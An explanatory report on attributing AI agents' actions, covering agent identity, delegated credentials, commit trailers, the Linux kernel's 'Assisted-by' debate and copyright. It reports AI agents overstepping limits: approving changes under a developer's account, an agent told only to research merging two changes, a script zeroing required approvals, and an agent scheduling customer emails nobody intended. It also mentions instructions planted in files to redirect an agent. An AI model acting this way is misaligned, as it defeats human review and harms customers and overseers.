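The small models' calculations measure how sensitive a choice is to each part of the history. Liu and colleagues say their traces don't establish a causal mechanism inside the model that acted or assign responsibility to individuals. Re-running the agent without the guide would give better evidence of causation, but it wouldn't show who was at fault.

Re-runs cannot show how the outdated guide reached the repository. The finance department may have written it in good faith and forgotten to remove it, or an attacker may have planted it to make the company harass its customers. If the text is the same, it influences the model in the same way, and every re-run gives the same result. However, an attacker would plainly be at fault, while the finance department would be at most careless.

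A cause can also have a large influence without anyone being at fault. The developer's request to correct the totals was reasonable, and it shaped almost every step of the session.

Someone can be at fault for failing to act, but a method that ranks parts of the conversation by influence can't find an omission that isn't in the conversation. For example, the developer may have been responsible for checking the scheduler after the session and not done so, or an administrator may never have required approval for new scheduled jobs. A but-for test could include both omissions, but only if an investigator had already thought of them as things someone should have done.

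That "should" has to come from outside the causal model. Whether the agent should have asked before registering the job depends on what the company had authorised it to do, and whether the finance department should have deleted the guide depends on whose job it was to maintain it. Legal fault depends on further rules as well.

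## Which agent acted, and on whose authority

An investigator has to establish which agent acted before finding out what the company had authorised it to do. Logs often record a single name for each action, and that name may belong to neither the agent nor the person who authorised it.

### Four identities behind one name

A full answer to "who did this?" has four parts. The last is the principal, the person or organisation on whose authority the agent acts.

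| Identity | In the invoice case | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The AI lab's model and its version | Which of many simultaneous sessions acted |
| Instance | The agent in this one session | Whose login it used |
| Account | `billing_app`, or the developer's own login | Whether a person, a script or an agent was using it |
| Principal | The developer, on behalf of the company | Whether the developer chose this particular action |

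*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines an instance roughly as one user's continuous chat session. Two instances of the same model can behave very differently if their users give them different instructions or an attacker hijacks one of them. A single instance can also use several accounts, and several people and agents can share one account.

If the agent had used the developer's own login for everything, the developer's name would be on the 1,200 database changes, the edit to `billing.py` in the code repository and the nightly job in the scheduler. The finance team would also receive a message that seemed to come from a colleague. The four records would agree only because all four systems received the same login, so their agreement would not be strong evidence that a person did the work.

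Conversely, a developer who changed an invoice by hand could blame the agent, and no one could disprove it from these records.

AI agents' actions often can't be distinguished from their users' actions, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard. The paper recommends replacing this impersonation with delegation, in which the agent proves that it is authorized to act for the user but remains identifiable as a separate entity.

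### Two projects that checked their own records

An outsider usually can't measure how much agent work a repository attributes to people, because the repository is the only evidence. Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE*, could measure it because they already knew the answer. Their agents translated a central part of the proof of MIP\* = RE, a theorem in quantum complexity theory, into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Agents wrote all 126,367 lines of the finished library and made every commit. The repository recorded those commits like this:

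| How the repository recorded the commit | Commits |
|---|---|
| Under an account named after an agent | 464 |
| Under a person's account, with an agent as co-author | 324 |
| Under a person's account, with no sign of an agent | 1,990 |
| Total | 2,778 |

Only 788 of the agents' commits, or 28.4%, carried an explicit mark, so counting marks would have missed more than two thirds of them. Nobody had tried to hide the agents' work, but in the early phase agents ran in the researchers' own terminals and used whatever Git credentials were on the machine. The team set up separate bot accounts and co-author trailers (labelled lines at the end of a commit message) only later.

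In the project's code reviews, GitHub likewise classed 782 replies to review comments as coming from ordinary users, but automated agents had posted them with developers' credentials.

A wrong name on an approval is more serious, because companies use approvals to show that a second person checked a change. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examined this problem at Bashi AI, a London start-up where Manji leads a team of three engineers. From 3 October 2026, the main branch of the company's code accepted a change only if someone other than its author had approved it. By 16 October, 263 changes had passed that check, excluding those from a bot that updates dependencies. For 71 of them, the only valid approval came from an agent using Manji's account.

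GitHub recorded all 71 as ordinary approvals by Manji. For some of them, Manji made the decision and an agent submitted it; for others, Manji left the decision to the agent. Nobody recorded which were which, so nobody can now tell how many of the 71 approvals reflected Manji's own judgement.

Manji could establish this much only by matching GitHub's records to saved transcripts of the agents' sessions, which Claude Code deletes after about 30 days. The proportion may not be typical, because the study covers one small company and was done by the person whose account the agents used. But the same thing can happen wherever an agent uses someone else's login.

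The shared login also let the agents change the approval rules. On 29 September, before the company enforced the check consistently, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one change, and restored the setting ten seconds later. In August, an agent instructed to do research and take no action merged two changes. Manji recommends giving agents their own identities and keeping approval credentials for people. The approval count must also exclude reviews from agents, because on GitHub an account with permission to propose changes can also submit reviews.

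Platforms have begun to add the missing fields. According to *Where Accountability Lives* (2026), GitHub's audit log for organisations can mark an event's actor as an AI agent and link the event to the agent's session. This presumably works only when GitHub can tell that an agent is acting, which it could not do for a session that used a laptop's credentials. Cursor gives its agents a signed token that outsiders can check against published keys. The token shows which product did the work, but not whether the human or the agent is the author.

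### Identifiers and agent cards

In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues propose attaching an identifier to an agent's outputs, including its requests to other services, but leave three choices open.

One question is which outputs should carry an identifier. An image can carry a watermark, and a request to another service can include identifying text in its header. It may be enough to label significant actions, such as purchases or requests for large amounts of computing power.

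Someone also has to decide who can see the identifier. In the invoice case, the finance team might see only that an agent sent the message, while the messaging service would receive a code that the company could match to a session. The developer's name could stay inside the company.

The last choice is how specific to make the attribution. "An AI agent sent this" is enough for a reader who wants to know whether they are dealing with a person, but an investigator needs an identifier for the particular instance. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends identifiers that distinguish instances because otherwise nobody could tell apart the actions of several identical agents working together.

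An identifier can also lead to an agent card, a description of the agent that others can consult before dealing with it. Chan and colleagues suggest three groups of information, which might look like this for the billing agent:

| Part of the card | Possible entries |
|---|---|
| The underlying system | Model and version, results of safety evaluations, earlier incidents |
| This instance | Started by the developer to correct invoice totals; can use the shell, the database and the messaging service; ends with the session |
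| The people and organisations involved | The developer, the company, the AI lab, the tool providers |

The entry "ends with the session" would describe the agent correctly but mislead readers about its effects, because the nightly job keeps running after the session ends. A more useful card would also list the agent's ability to create scheduled jobs.

Identifiers become more useful when a company combines them with real-time monitoring and activity logs. Monitoring can stop an action before it takes effect. For example, a monitor could require the developer to confirm any new job that can email customers before it runs. Monitoring does not require storing the session, which matters to customers who have asked a provider not to keep logs. However, it catches only problems that someone can recognise immediately, so Chan and colleagues also want logs that investigators can study afterwards.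 Some of those logs would have to be kept long after the agent is gone, since its effects may be delayed.

Chan and colleagues present these measures as options that need more study, and suggest collecting more information only where the risk is higher.

### How to check an identifier

An identifier is of little use if anyone can copy it. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues describe three ways to abuse an ID. An attacker can alter a genuine ID on its way to the recipient, invent an ID and attribute it to a trusted company, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Encrypted connections deal with the first and digital signatures with the second. To prevent the third, the company has to bind the ID to a particular output or request, so that it doesn't work with any other. Even then, the recipient has to trust that the issuer put correct information in the ID.

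One proposed identifier has two parts, one for the system and one for the instance, and links to any agent that created the instance and any agents the instance created. In one of the proposal's scenarios, a user's agent starts several others, possibly through different companies, to make scam phone calls. Each call record contains the calling agent's ID, and investigators follow the links back to the first agent and its user.

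These links are easy to break. A user can copy the text of an old session into a new one, and the company that runs the agent may not detect that the new session continues the old one. A user can also combine agents from two companies into a third system that neither company can see.

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, point out that an ordinary access token for one service can't link an agent's activity across several services, or connect a sub-agent to the agent that created it. They distinguish an agent's ID from identity binding and certification, which could be attached to the ID. Identity binding connects the agent to a legal person, as a number plate connects a car to its owner. In certification, someone vouches for a property of the agent, such as which tools it can use.

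Certification can be misleading. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* gives the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often did no checks. One study found that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than sites without it.

Chan and colleagues also suggest separate channels for agent traffic, so that a service could require IDs there, or close the channel in an emergency without shutting people out. But they acknowledge that agents can write software that contacts the same services. The nightly job, for example, is an ordinary program by the time it sends an email, so there would be no reason to send that email through a channel for agents.

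### Delegating authority, step by step

Delegation has to give a service both the agent's identity and its permissions. Most proposals build on OAuth, a standard that lets, for example, a calendar application read a traveller's bookings from an airline without the traveller's password. OpenID Connect extends OAuth with information about who the user is.

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, extend both to agents. In the invoice case, their design would work like this:

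1. The developer logs in to the company's identity provider, which issues a signed token with the developer's details.
2. The developer registers the agent, which gets its own token with a unique identifier and perhaps a description of its limitations.
3. The developer signs a third token, the delegation. It contains hashes of the first two, the limits on what the agent may do, and an expiry time.
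4. The agent presents the delegation to the database. The database checks the signatures, the expiry time, whether the developer has withdrawn the permission, and whether the requested change is within the limits.
5. If everything is in order, the database makes the change and can log it under both names.

The hashes in step 3 tie the permission to one user and one agent. Without them, the database might accept a genuine permission that the developer gave to another agent.

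OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, an IETF standard from 2020, is another way to name both the developer and the agent in one token. The agent sends an authorization server one token for the developer and one for itself, and receives a new token that names the developer as its subject and the agent in the `act` (actor) field. If the server leaves out the actor, the service can identify only the developer, and the agent is impersonating its user again.

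The same exchange works when one agent passes work to another. Suppose the billing agent asks a second agent to check the new totals, which requires only reading them:

| Field | Billing agent's token | Checking agent's token |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The developer | The developer |
| Actor | Billing agent | Checking agent, with the billing agent listed as the previous actor |
| Permission | Read invoices and change totals | Read invoices |
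| Expires | 15:00 | 14:30 |

The standard requires the service to decide based on the subject and the current actor. Earlier actors are listed for information only. The standard lets the authorization server decide how much permission the second token grants, so a badly configured server could give the checking agent more than it needs.

A stricter method makes it mathematically impossible for a sub-agent to widen its permission. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, calls this cryptographic attenuation. One established design, the macaroon, uses a chain of keyed hashes:

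s_0 = MAC(K, identifier)

s_i = MAC(s_(i-1), restriction_i)

MAC is a hash function that needs a key, and K is a secret key that only the service holds. Each restriction is a line of text such as "read only". Suppose the billing agent holds s_1, which limits it to the invoice table. It can add "read only", compute s_2, and give the checking agent s_2 with the list of both restrictions. The checking agent could add more restrictions in the same way, but it can't remove "read only", because that would require s_1, which nobody can work out from s_2. The service recomputes the chain from K and the listed restrictions, then compares the result with the value the agent sent.

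This guarantees that permissions never grow as agents pass them on, but not that they were sensible to begin with. The survey notes that the choice of limits may depend on a model. South and colleagues suggest letting users describe the limits in ordinary words, which a model translates into formal rules for the user to approve. The formal rules are much more reliable than the original description, but users can miss mistakes in the translation and may stop reading the rules if approval requests come too often.

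### Delegation that outlasts the session

According to South, existing OAuth methods handle delegated credentials well when the user is present and everything belongs to one organisation, but they may fall short when an agent works across organisations, continues without its user, or serves several people at once.

The developer's delegation might expire at three o'clock that afternoon, but the scheduler runs the nightly job with the billing system's account, which doesn't expire. Two weeks later, the job sends its emails without using the agent's token. The company could require every scheduled job to have its own delegated credential, which names the agent and the developer and lapses unless someone renews it. If that credential had lapsed before the first emails were due, someone would have had to look at the job.

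Withdrawing permission is also harder when several people share an agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes VERA, a system that represents permissions as a graph. When one person withdraws a permission, VERA removes the corresponding connection, but a shared agent keeps its access as long as another independent path of authorisation remains.

*Provable Authority* (2026) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which the user signs a mandate and a hash ties it to the contents of one transaction, so an agent can't use permission for one purchase to make another. The paper's own design also reserves part of the user's total limit before each payment. Without this step, two agents sharing a £500 limit could check the balance at the same moment and each spend £400.

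Few of these ideas are in general use, although the underlying tools exist. *AI Identity* (2026) reports that Block, a payments company, already combines OAuth with standards that give each running program a cryptographic identity. In February 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, published a concept paper for a project to show how companies could apply existing identity standards to software and AI agents. NIST sought comments on how to identify agents, limit their authority and audit their actions. The paper is an early step and doesn't require anyone to adopt a particular method.

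### Signing requests on the open web

Delegation tokens help when an agent connects through an interface designed for software. Many agents instead operate a browser, clicking and typing as a person would, and South notes that this bypasses the controls on software interfaces. The website can usually identify the visiting program only by the browser's description of itself, and any program can send the same description as an ordinary copy of Chrome.

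A signed request is harder to fake. The agent's operator publishes a public key at a known web address, and its software signs details of each request, such as the website's name and the time. The website checks the signature against the published key. Because these details are signed, another site can't reuse the signature, and the signature soon expires.

OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's web requests this way in 2025, and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol authenticates shopping agents to merchants. Such a signature usually identifies the company that runs the agent, but not necessarily the user or the instance. A shop that receives two strange orders may therefore be unable to tell whether they came from the same session.

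Many agents still don't sign their traffic, so a website can't assume that unsigned traffic comes from humans. The 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 prominent agents, found that most had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. The survey relied mainly on public documentation, so some agents may identify themselves even though their developers haven't documented it.

### Privacy, exclusion and agents without identifiers

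The main objection to identifying agents is that it also identifies people. If an agent reads, shops and writes on someone's behalf, a record of its activity is close to a record of that person's life. *IDs for AI Systems* compares a lasting identifier to a cookie that follows a user from site to site. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* adds that weaker anonymity could expose people to harassment and discourage whistleblowers.

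Pseudonyms remove part of this risk. A trusted intermediary could hold the user's real name and release it only under set conditions, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. The agent could also use a different identifier with each service, but that would make it harder to connect its actions across services, which is one purpose of IDs. With OpenID Connect, the identity provider can track which services each agent uses. South and colleagues suggest credentials that reveal only selected facts and don't need a central provider for every check, but the software for these is less mature.

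An ID requirement could also shut out people who run open models at home, because they have no company to issue an ID. If banks and shops accepted only agents from a few approved companies, these people would have to switch to one of those agents, and the companies would gain power over everyone else. A free, automatic issuing service could help, as Let's Encrypt did for website security certificates. *IDs for AI Systems* recommends limited trials in high-stakes settings such as large payments, and says that agents without IDs should still have access to services. That seems the right balance for now, since a forged restaurant booking does much less damage than a forged bank transfer.

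The harder problem is that people with the most to hide can avoid the system. A user can run a downloaded model on a private computer, leave out the ID and have the agent imitate a person in a browser. Chan and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could look for large deployments and that services could refuse agents without IDs. Neither measure would reliably catch a single agent on a laptop. A user could also lend a valid ID to someone else's agent.

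A valid ID on a request is therefore good evidence of which agent sent it, unless someone has stolen or lent the ID, but a missing ID is only weak evidence that no agent was involved. For example, none of the 1,990 unmarked commits in the MIP\* = RE project were human work.

### Permission is not intent

Suppose the company had given the agent its own identity, and the developer had signed a delegation allowing it to change invoice totals and register scheduled jobs. When the agent registered the nightly job, the server would find a valid signature, an unexpired token and a permission that covered the action. It would accept the job, and 300 customers would still get an unwanted email.

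Every check was correct about whether the agent had permission. The developer may have included scheduled jobs so that the agent could check the totals overnight, and may not have thought about emails. The credential records the permission but not the reason for it.

A valid credential also can't show why the agent acted. If the instruction to send reminders had come from an attacker who planted it in a file, the agent would have presented the same token, and the server would have accepted it. Unlike in credential theft, the agent would have been using its own credential, but for a purpose its principal never had.

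Narrower permissions reduce the damage. The delegation could have allowed jobs that read the database but not jobs that send email. South and colleagues favour such limits on an agent's data and tools because ordinary software can enforce them exactly. These limits work less well for open-ended tasks such as "correct the invoices", which covers many combinations of actions, some of them harmful even when each action is acceptable by itself. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes Bounded Agents, a system that keeps a history of the session and rejects prohibited combinations, but someone has to think of a combination before the system can prohibit it.

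South and colleagues also suggest including a summary of the agent's goal in the delegation token. If the token had contained "correct wrong invoice totals", the server could have compared that goal with a job that emails customers, then asked the developer to confirm. That comparison requires interpretation, unlike checking a signature, and a reminder about a corrected invoice could look like part of the task.

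## Marking AI authorship in code

Credentials can show what an agent was allowed to do, but not who wrote the result. For code, people usually look for the author in git, which stores the history of most software projects. In the invoice case, git would record the edit to `billing.py` and the new lines in the dependency file. The 1,200 rows, the message to finance and the scheduler's entry for the nightly job exist outside the repository, so a mark in git can't cover them. It can't cover `fix_totals.py` either unless someone commits the script, and people often delete such scripts after one use.

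### What a commit records

Each commit stores the state of the project's files, the hash of the previous commit, and some information about the change:

- The author is whoever wrote the change, identified by a name and an email address.
- The committer is whoever added it to the repository. This is often the same person, but not when a maintainer applies a patch (a proposed change) that a contributor sent by email.
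- The message explains the change, and may end with trailers.
- An optional digital signature shows that someone with a particular private key made the commit.

Git copies the author's name and email address from a settings file without checking them, so anyone can commit under any name. A cryptographic signature is much harder to fake, but it is evidence only of who made the commit, not of who wrote the code. If an agent could use a developer's signing key, its commits would carry that developer's valid signature.

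A commit's hash covers its author and committer names, its message and the hash of the commit before it, so correcting a trailer changes the hash of that commit and every later one. Developers try to avoid this once colleagues have copied the history, so a wrong trailer usually stays.

An agent can appear in a commit in several ways. For the edit to `billing.py`, the possibilities are:

| How the agent appears | Author field | Last line of the message |
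|---|---|---|
| As author | Billing assistant | None needed |
| As co-author | The developer | `Co-authored-by: Billing assistant` |
| In another trailer | The developer | `Assisted-by: LLM` |
| Not at all | The developer | None |

The agent's default settings often determine which of these happens. Robbes and colleagues searched GitHub on 20 October 2025 for traces left by agents and found that the traces vary by product. The table gives the approximate number of matches for each product's most common name or address in commits, and for branches (separate lines of work) whose names begin with the product's name.

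| Agent | Commits | Branches |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.7 million | 20,700 |
| Codex | 305 | 2.1 million |
| Cursor | 206,000 | 209,000 |
| Copilot | 190,000 | 338,000 |

Codex's traces were in branch names and in 2.3 million labels, which people and programs attach to pull requests. Counting only commits would make it seem that hardly anyone used Codex. The branch and label counts can't be added together to get a total, because one pull request can have both.

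Agents also leave files of instructions and settings, such as the 110,000 files named `CLAUDE.md` that Robbes and colleagues found. Such a file is evidence that somebody set up an agent for the project at least once, but not that the agent wrote any particular line. Older tools that complete code as a person types leave so few traces that Robbes and colleagues consider it essentially impossible to tell from a repository whether anyone used them. They expect the traces of agents to keep changing, so searches that worked in October 2025 may already miss a lot.

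### The Linux kernel's "Assisted-by" tag

Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, spent much of 2026 arguing about how to mark AI's contribution to a change. Their rules treat this separately from who vouches for the change.

A person adds a "Signed-off-by" trailer to certify the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that the contributor wrote the change or otherwise has the right to submit it under the project's licence. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, AI agents must not add this trailer, because only humans can legally certify this. The person who submits the patch has to review all AI-generated code, check that it complies with the licence and take full responsibility for it. Because people can sign off on code they didn't write, a sign-off is poor evidence of who wrote it.

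The Linux kernel has a separate trailer for AI help, "Assisted-by". The policy grew out of a meeting of kernel maintainers in late 2025 and came with Linux 7.0 in spring 2026, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). The tag originally included the tool and the model, as in `Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus`. Some other projects are much stricter. Gentoo, a version of Linux, banned AI-generated contributions in 2024, and NetBSD, another operating system, requires written approval from its core developers before anyone adds such code.

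On 1 July 2026, in *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, kernel developer Christian Brauner (2026) proposed simplifying the kernel's rule by replacing the names with a plain `Assisted-by: LLM`, for "large language model". Brauner objected that the project's history had become free advertising for AI companies, and couldn't see what anyone would use the names for. Brauner would have preferred to drop disclosure, because most people outside the core group of contributors ignored the rule anyway.

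Jonathan Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, replied with two possible uses for the model names. If a court ruling on copyright went against a particular model, the project could find the commits that the model might have tainted. The project could also find a model's commits if the model turned out to be prone to a certain kind of security flaw. Corbet couldn't say whether either use would prove valuable. In the first test version of Linux 7.2, 706 commits had the tag, about 5% of the total. Corbet thought the project should either enforce the tagging rule or abandon it.

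The next day, Jeff Layton proposed dropping the requirement, in *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution* (2026). Layton gave much the same reasons as Brauner: many people didn't comply, the tags advertised proprietary products, and nobody had explained why the project was collecting the information.

Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the Linux kernel's stable releases, explained that reviewers wanted to know when someone had used a language model so that they could review the patch accordingly, and that any name in the tag would serve this purpose, even an invented one. He wanted the project to get more people to add the tag. Lorenzo Stoakes (2026) agreed that the tags were useful even if many were missing, and suggested that contributors also say roughly how much of a patch a model had generated. A proposed addition to the kernel's contributor guide would have warned that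 leaving out the tag could delay a contributor's work.

Several people thought the most important thing to record was how a contributor had used AI. One idea, quoted in a reply from Brauner (2026), was to add a comment to the tag, such as "translate commit message" or "generate some test cases". Konstantin Ryabitsev (2026) had already taught an agent to write a short list of uses, as in `Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]`. This is much more informative than the name of a model, because a reviewer has little reason to worry about a translated message but good reason to look closely at a design that came from a model.

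Brauner doubted that anyone would enforce such detail across the whole kernel, and suggested letting each part of the project make its own rules. Brauner also asked why information that was useful mainly during review had to stay in the history permanently. Laurent Pinchart (2026) proposed putting this information in the cover letter, an email that introduces a set of patches but doesn't become part of the repository. Pinchart pointed to Kubernetes, a large project for running software across many machines. It requires contributors to disclose AI help but forbids them to list AI as a co-author or use an "Assisted-by" trailer.

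On 22 July, Corbet prepared Brauner's change but hesitated to apply it without a clear consensus. At least one maintainer was already deleting the tags from patches before accepting them. The project then adopted the plain `Assisted-by: LLM`. This addressed the complaint about advertising and still showed reviewers that an LLM had been used, but it gave up both uses Corbet had described, because nobody can search for one model's commits if every tag is the same.

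The compromise didn't last long. In October, Sasha Levin, who had pushed for a written policy the year before, proposed removing the requirement. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that about 10% of the 18,533 commits in Linux 7.3 up to its seventh test version had the tag, although developers believed AI use was much more common. Some contributors had never heard of the rule, and others deliberately ignored it. Kroah-Hartman now supported removal. When Pinchart argued that the project still needed clear expectations about AI use, Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, rejected any rule against using particular tools and wrote that what mattered was whether developers understood their code.

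On 15 October, Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, described the removal of the tag requirement as decided and almost certain to go ahead. A day later, Linuxiac noted that several prominent maintainers supported the patch removing it, but that the patch was not yet part of the kernel. The sign-off rule would stay the same. Maintainers still wanted contributors to say how they had made their patches, but in the cover letter instead of in a tag.

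That seems reasonable for reviewers, who read the cover letter anyway. It is worse for anyone investigating a flaw years later, who would have to find the original email for each suspicious commit. The mailing list's archive is public, so this is possible but slow. However, the tags were already a poor basis for such a search if most AI-assisted commits lacked them.

The tags were no better for measuring AI use. The share of tagged commits rose from about 5% to about 10% between the two counts, but it may have risen because developers used AI more, followed the rule more often, or both.

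### When Copilot got credit for human work

A commit can also credit AI for work it didn't do. In March 2026, version 1.110 of Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, introduced a setting that adds `Co-authored-by: Copilot` to commits that contain AI-generated code. The setting was off by default, but on 16 April Microsoft's developers accepted a change that made the default `all`, which covers commits with any AI involvement, even the completion of a single line. According to It's FOSS's *Typical Microsoft! Turns Out VS Code Was Adding Copilot*, Microsoft didn't announce the change in the release notes or notify users.

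The trailer then began to appear on commits that involved no AI. Some developers found it even though they had turned off the editor's AI features. One had deleted a commit message that Copilot suggested and typed a new one, but Copilot still appeared as co-author. The editor added the trailer after the developer had finished the message, so the developer could not remove it before it entered the history.

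Dmitriy Vasyura, the Microsoft employee who had approved the change, apologised on Hacker News, a discussion site, for turning the setting on without enough scrutiny. He said that some customers expect the editor to mark AI-generated code, and that many similar tools do. Microsoft's fix turned the setting off by default again and corrected the bug that had marked commits made without Copilot. It's FOSS expected the fix to reach users in version 1.119.

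False credit and missing credit harm different people. The false Copilot trailers denied developers sole credit for their own work. They could also have led a project such as Gentoo to reject a patch that a person had written unaided. A missing trailer harms readers, because a reviewer who doesn't know the code's source may check it less carefully.

False credit is easier to discover than missing credit, because the trailer appears in the log and the developer knows whether Copilot was involved. Nothing similar alerts anyone to a missing trailer, and most of the agents' commits in the MIP\* = RE project lacked one.

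The two errors can also cancel out in a total. Suppose agents helped with 400 of a project's 1,000 commits, but 300 of those have no trailer, and a faulty editor adds trailers to 300 commits that people made alone. A count would find 400 marked commits, which is the correct total, although three quarters of the trailers are false.

Even an accurate trailer may be uninformative. With the setting at `all`, a commit in which Copilot completed one line would get the same trailer as one in which it wrote every file. A better design would suggest the trailer in the message editor, where the developer could correct it before committing. Developers could still delete accurate trailers, but the editor would no longer add false ones without their knowledge.

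### Marking individual lines

A trailer applies to a whole commit. If the developer had corrected a spelling mistake in the same commit as the agent's edit to `billing.py`, the trailer would cover both. Agent Trace, Cursor's draft format, instead records which lines came from AI.

Suppose the agent wrote lines 42 to 67 of `billing.py`. It also drafted lines 80 to 84, which the developer then partly rewrote before committing the file. The record might look like this:

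| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Format version | 0.1.0 |
| Record | A unique identifier and the time |
| Revision | The hash of the git commit |
| Tool | The coding agent's name and version |
| File | `billing.py` |
| Conversation | A link to the stored session |
| Contributor | `ai`, with the provider and name of the model |
| First range | Lines 42–67, with the content hash `murmur3:5c1f09ae` |
| Second range | Lines 80–84, with the contributor changed to `mixed` and a separate content hash |

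The label `mixed` covers both AI code that a person edited and human code that AI edited, so it doesn't show who wrote most of the lines. The format requires only its version number, an identifier, the time, and the files with their line ranges. The model, the link, the hash and the commit are optional. So a valid record could contain little more than the claim that AI wrote lines 1 to 50 of a file.

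The link to the conversation may be the most useful field, because a reviewer could follow it to see what the developer asked for. The link works only while somebody keeps the session. The format also does not specify where each tool should store the records themselves.

To find out who wrote a line in today's version of `billing.py`, a reviewer would take these steps:

1. Run `git blame`, a command that finds the commit that last changed each line.
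2. Find the Agent Trace record for that commit and file.
3. Check which of the recorded ranges contained the line at the time of that commit.

If a colleague has since added ten lines at the top of the file, line 50 is now line 60. The method still works, because `git blame` can also find the line's original number. Other ordinary changes cause more trouble. Searching for a passage with the same content hash is a second way to find the agent's 26 lines.

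| What happens to lines 42–67 | Lookup with `git blame` | Search by content hash |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague moves them to another file | Finds the colleague's commit, unless told to look for moved code | Works |
| The developer changes one line | Works for the other 25 | Fails for all 26 |
| A formatting tool indents every line | Finds the formatting commit, unless told to ignore spaces | Fails, unless the hash ignores spaces |
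| A colleague merges the branch in the usual way | Works | Works |
| A colleague combines the branch's commits into one (a squash merge) | Fails, unless a tool updates the record | Works |

The squash merge creates a new commit with a new hash, but the record still contains the old hash. Rebasing, which copies commits onto a newer version of the project, has the same effect. Cursor leaves both cases to whoever implements the format, but notes that Jujutsu, a newer alternative to git, gives each change an identifier that stays the same through a rebase.

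Two small changes can make both methods fail. Suppose the developer changes line 50 and a colleague later moves the passage to another file. An ordinary `git blame` attributes the passage to the colleague's commit, and the hash no longer matches because of the developer's edit. The reviewer can no longer trace the passage to the agent, even though the agent wrote 25 of its 26 lines.

Very short passages cause false matches. If the agent wrote a line containing only a closing bracket, its hash would match identical lines throughout the project. The hash in Cursor's example is also only eight digits long. It comes from murmur3, a fast function that isn't designed to stop people from deliberately creating a match, so it is suitable for finding moved code but not for proving who wrote it.

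Deletions are harder still to record. Cursor's definition of a contribution includes them, but the record can only refer to lines that exist in the recorded version of the file. If the agent had fixed the totals by removing a faulty line from `billing.py`, the record would have no line range for that change.

Agent Trace is more precise than a trailer when someone first commits the code, but its records become less reliable as people change that code. Teams that want to keep relying on the records would need a tool that updates them with every merge, move and edit.

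### How much of the code did AI write?

Companies often report the share of their code that AI writes. This figure means very little unless they define what counts as written by AI, even if every authorship mark used to calculate it is correct.

Suppose a team has a project of 50,000 lines, all written by people. In one week it makes ten commits that add 2,000 lines:

- In one commit, an agent writes 1,100 lines of tests.
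- In five commits, people write 250 lines and the agent writes 50.
- In four commits, people write 600 lines without any AI.

Only three of the six commits that involved the agent have a trailer. A month later, the team deletes 1,000 lines of the tests because they check the same things repeatedly. The share of "AI-written" code could then be any of these:

| What the team counts | Calculation | AI's share |
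|---|---|---|
| Commits with any help from the agent | 6 of 10 | 60% |
| Lines added that week | 1,150 of 2,000 | 57.5% |
| Commits with a trailer | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| Lines from that week that remain after a month | 150 of 1,000 | 15% |
| Commits that the agent wrote alone | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| All lines in the project at the end of the week | 1,150 of 52,000 | 2.2% |

A sales department would probably choose the first figure and a sceptic the last, though both are accurate. Reviewers can use the number of commits with any AI help to estimate how often to expect machine-written code. The share of lines that remain is more useful to the project's maintainers.

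The share of an AI tool's suggestions that developers accept can differ widely from the share of code that the tool writes. Robbes and colleagues cite a study of CodeCompose, Meta's code-completion tool, in which developers accepted 22% of the tool's suggestions and the tool generated 8% of the company's code. Both figures come from an earlier generation of tools, so they don't show how much code agents write at Meta now.

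The kernel's figure for 2026 is the share of commits that have the tag, excluding merge commits. It doesn't show that AI wrote 10% of the new code in Linux 7.3. The tag covers any help from a language model, so AI may have written only a small part of a tagged commit, and many untagged commits may contain AI-written code. The true share of lines could be higher or lower than 10%.

### Why the marks do not settle copyright

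In the United States, copyright protects only works with a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in 2025. People who use AI can still claim copyright in their own contributions, according to US Copyright Office guidance quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026). Someone who puts AI-generated text into a longer work should claim the parts that a human wrote. A person can also claim the creative selection and arrangement of human and AI material.

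LPAR, a personal blog, argues that dropping the "Assisted-by" tag could make the kernel's licence, the GPL, unenforceable in the US. The GPL requires anyone who distributes a modified version of the kernel to share its source code, and enforcing this depends on copyright. According to the blog, nobody can claim copyright in the human-written parts if they can't be told apart from the parts that came from AI.

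Copyright depends on what people contributed, not on whether a commit message mentions AI. The kernel's developers wrote much of it before language models existed, and they don't lose their rights in that code because a later commit lacks a tag. Poor records could still make a lawsuit harder, since the developers might have to show which parts of a disputed file they wrote. The tag would give limited help with this, because it is the same whether a model wrote the entire patch or only translated the commit message.

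Similarly, Microsoft's false trailers didn't take away any developer's copyright, and deleting an accurate trailer wouldn't create copyright in text that a model composed.

Line ranges are closer to what a court would need, but they don't measure creative contribution either. In the invoice case, the developer asked for correct totals and accepted the agent's lines 42 to 67, which is probably too little to make the developer the author of those lines. Lines 80 to 84 are less clear because the developer partly rewrote them, and the label `mixed` doesn't show how much. The company would need the earlier draft to find out.

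None of these marks would show whether the model had reproduced someone else's code, which could infringe copyright. The kernel's rules leave that risk with the person who signs off. That person has to certify that they have the right to submit the code, often without a practical way to check where the model's lines came from.

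## Inferring authorship when marks are missing

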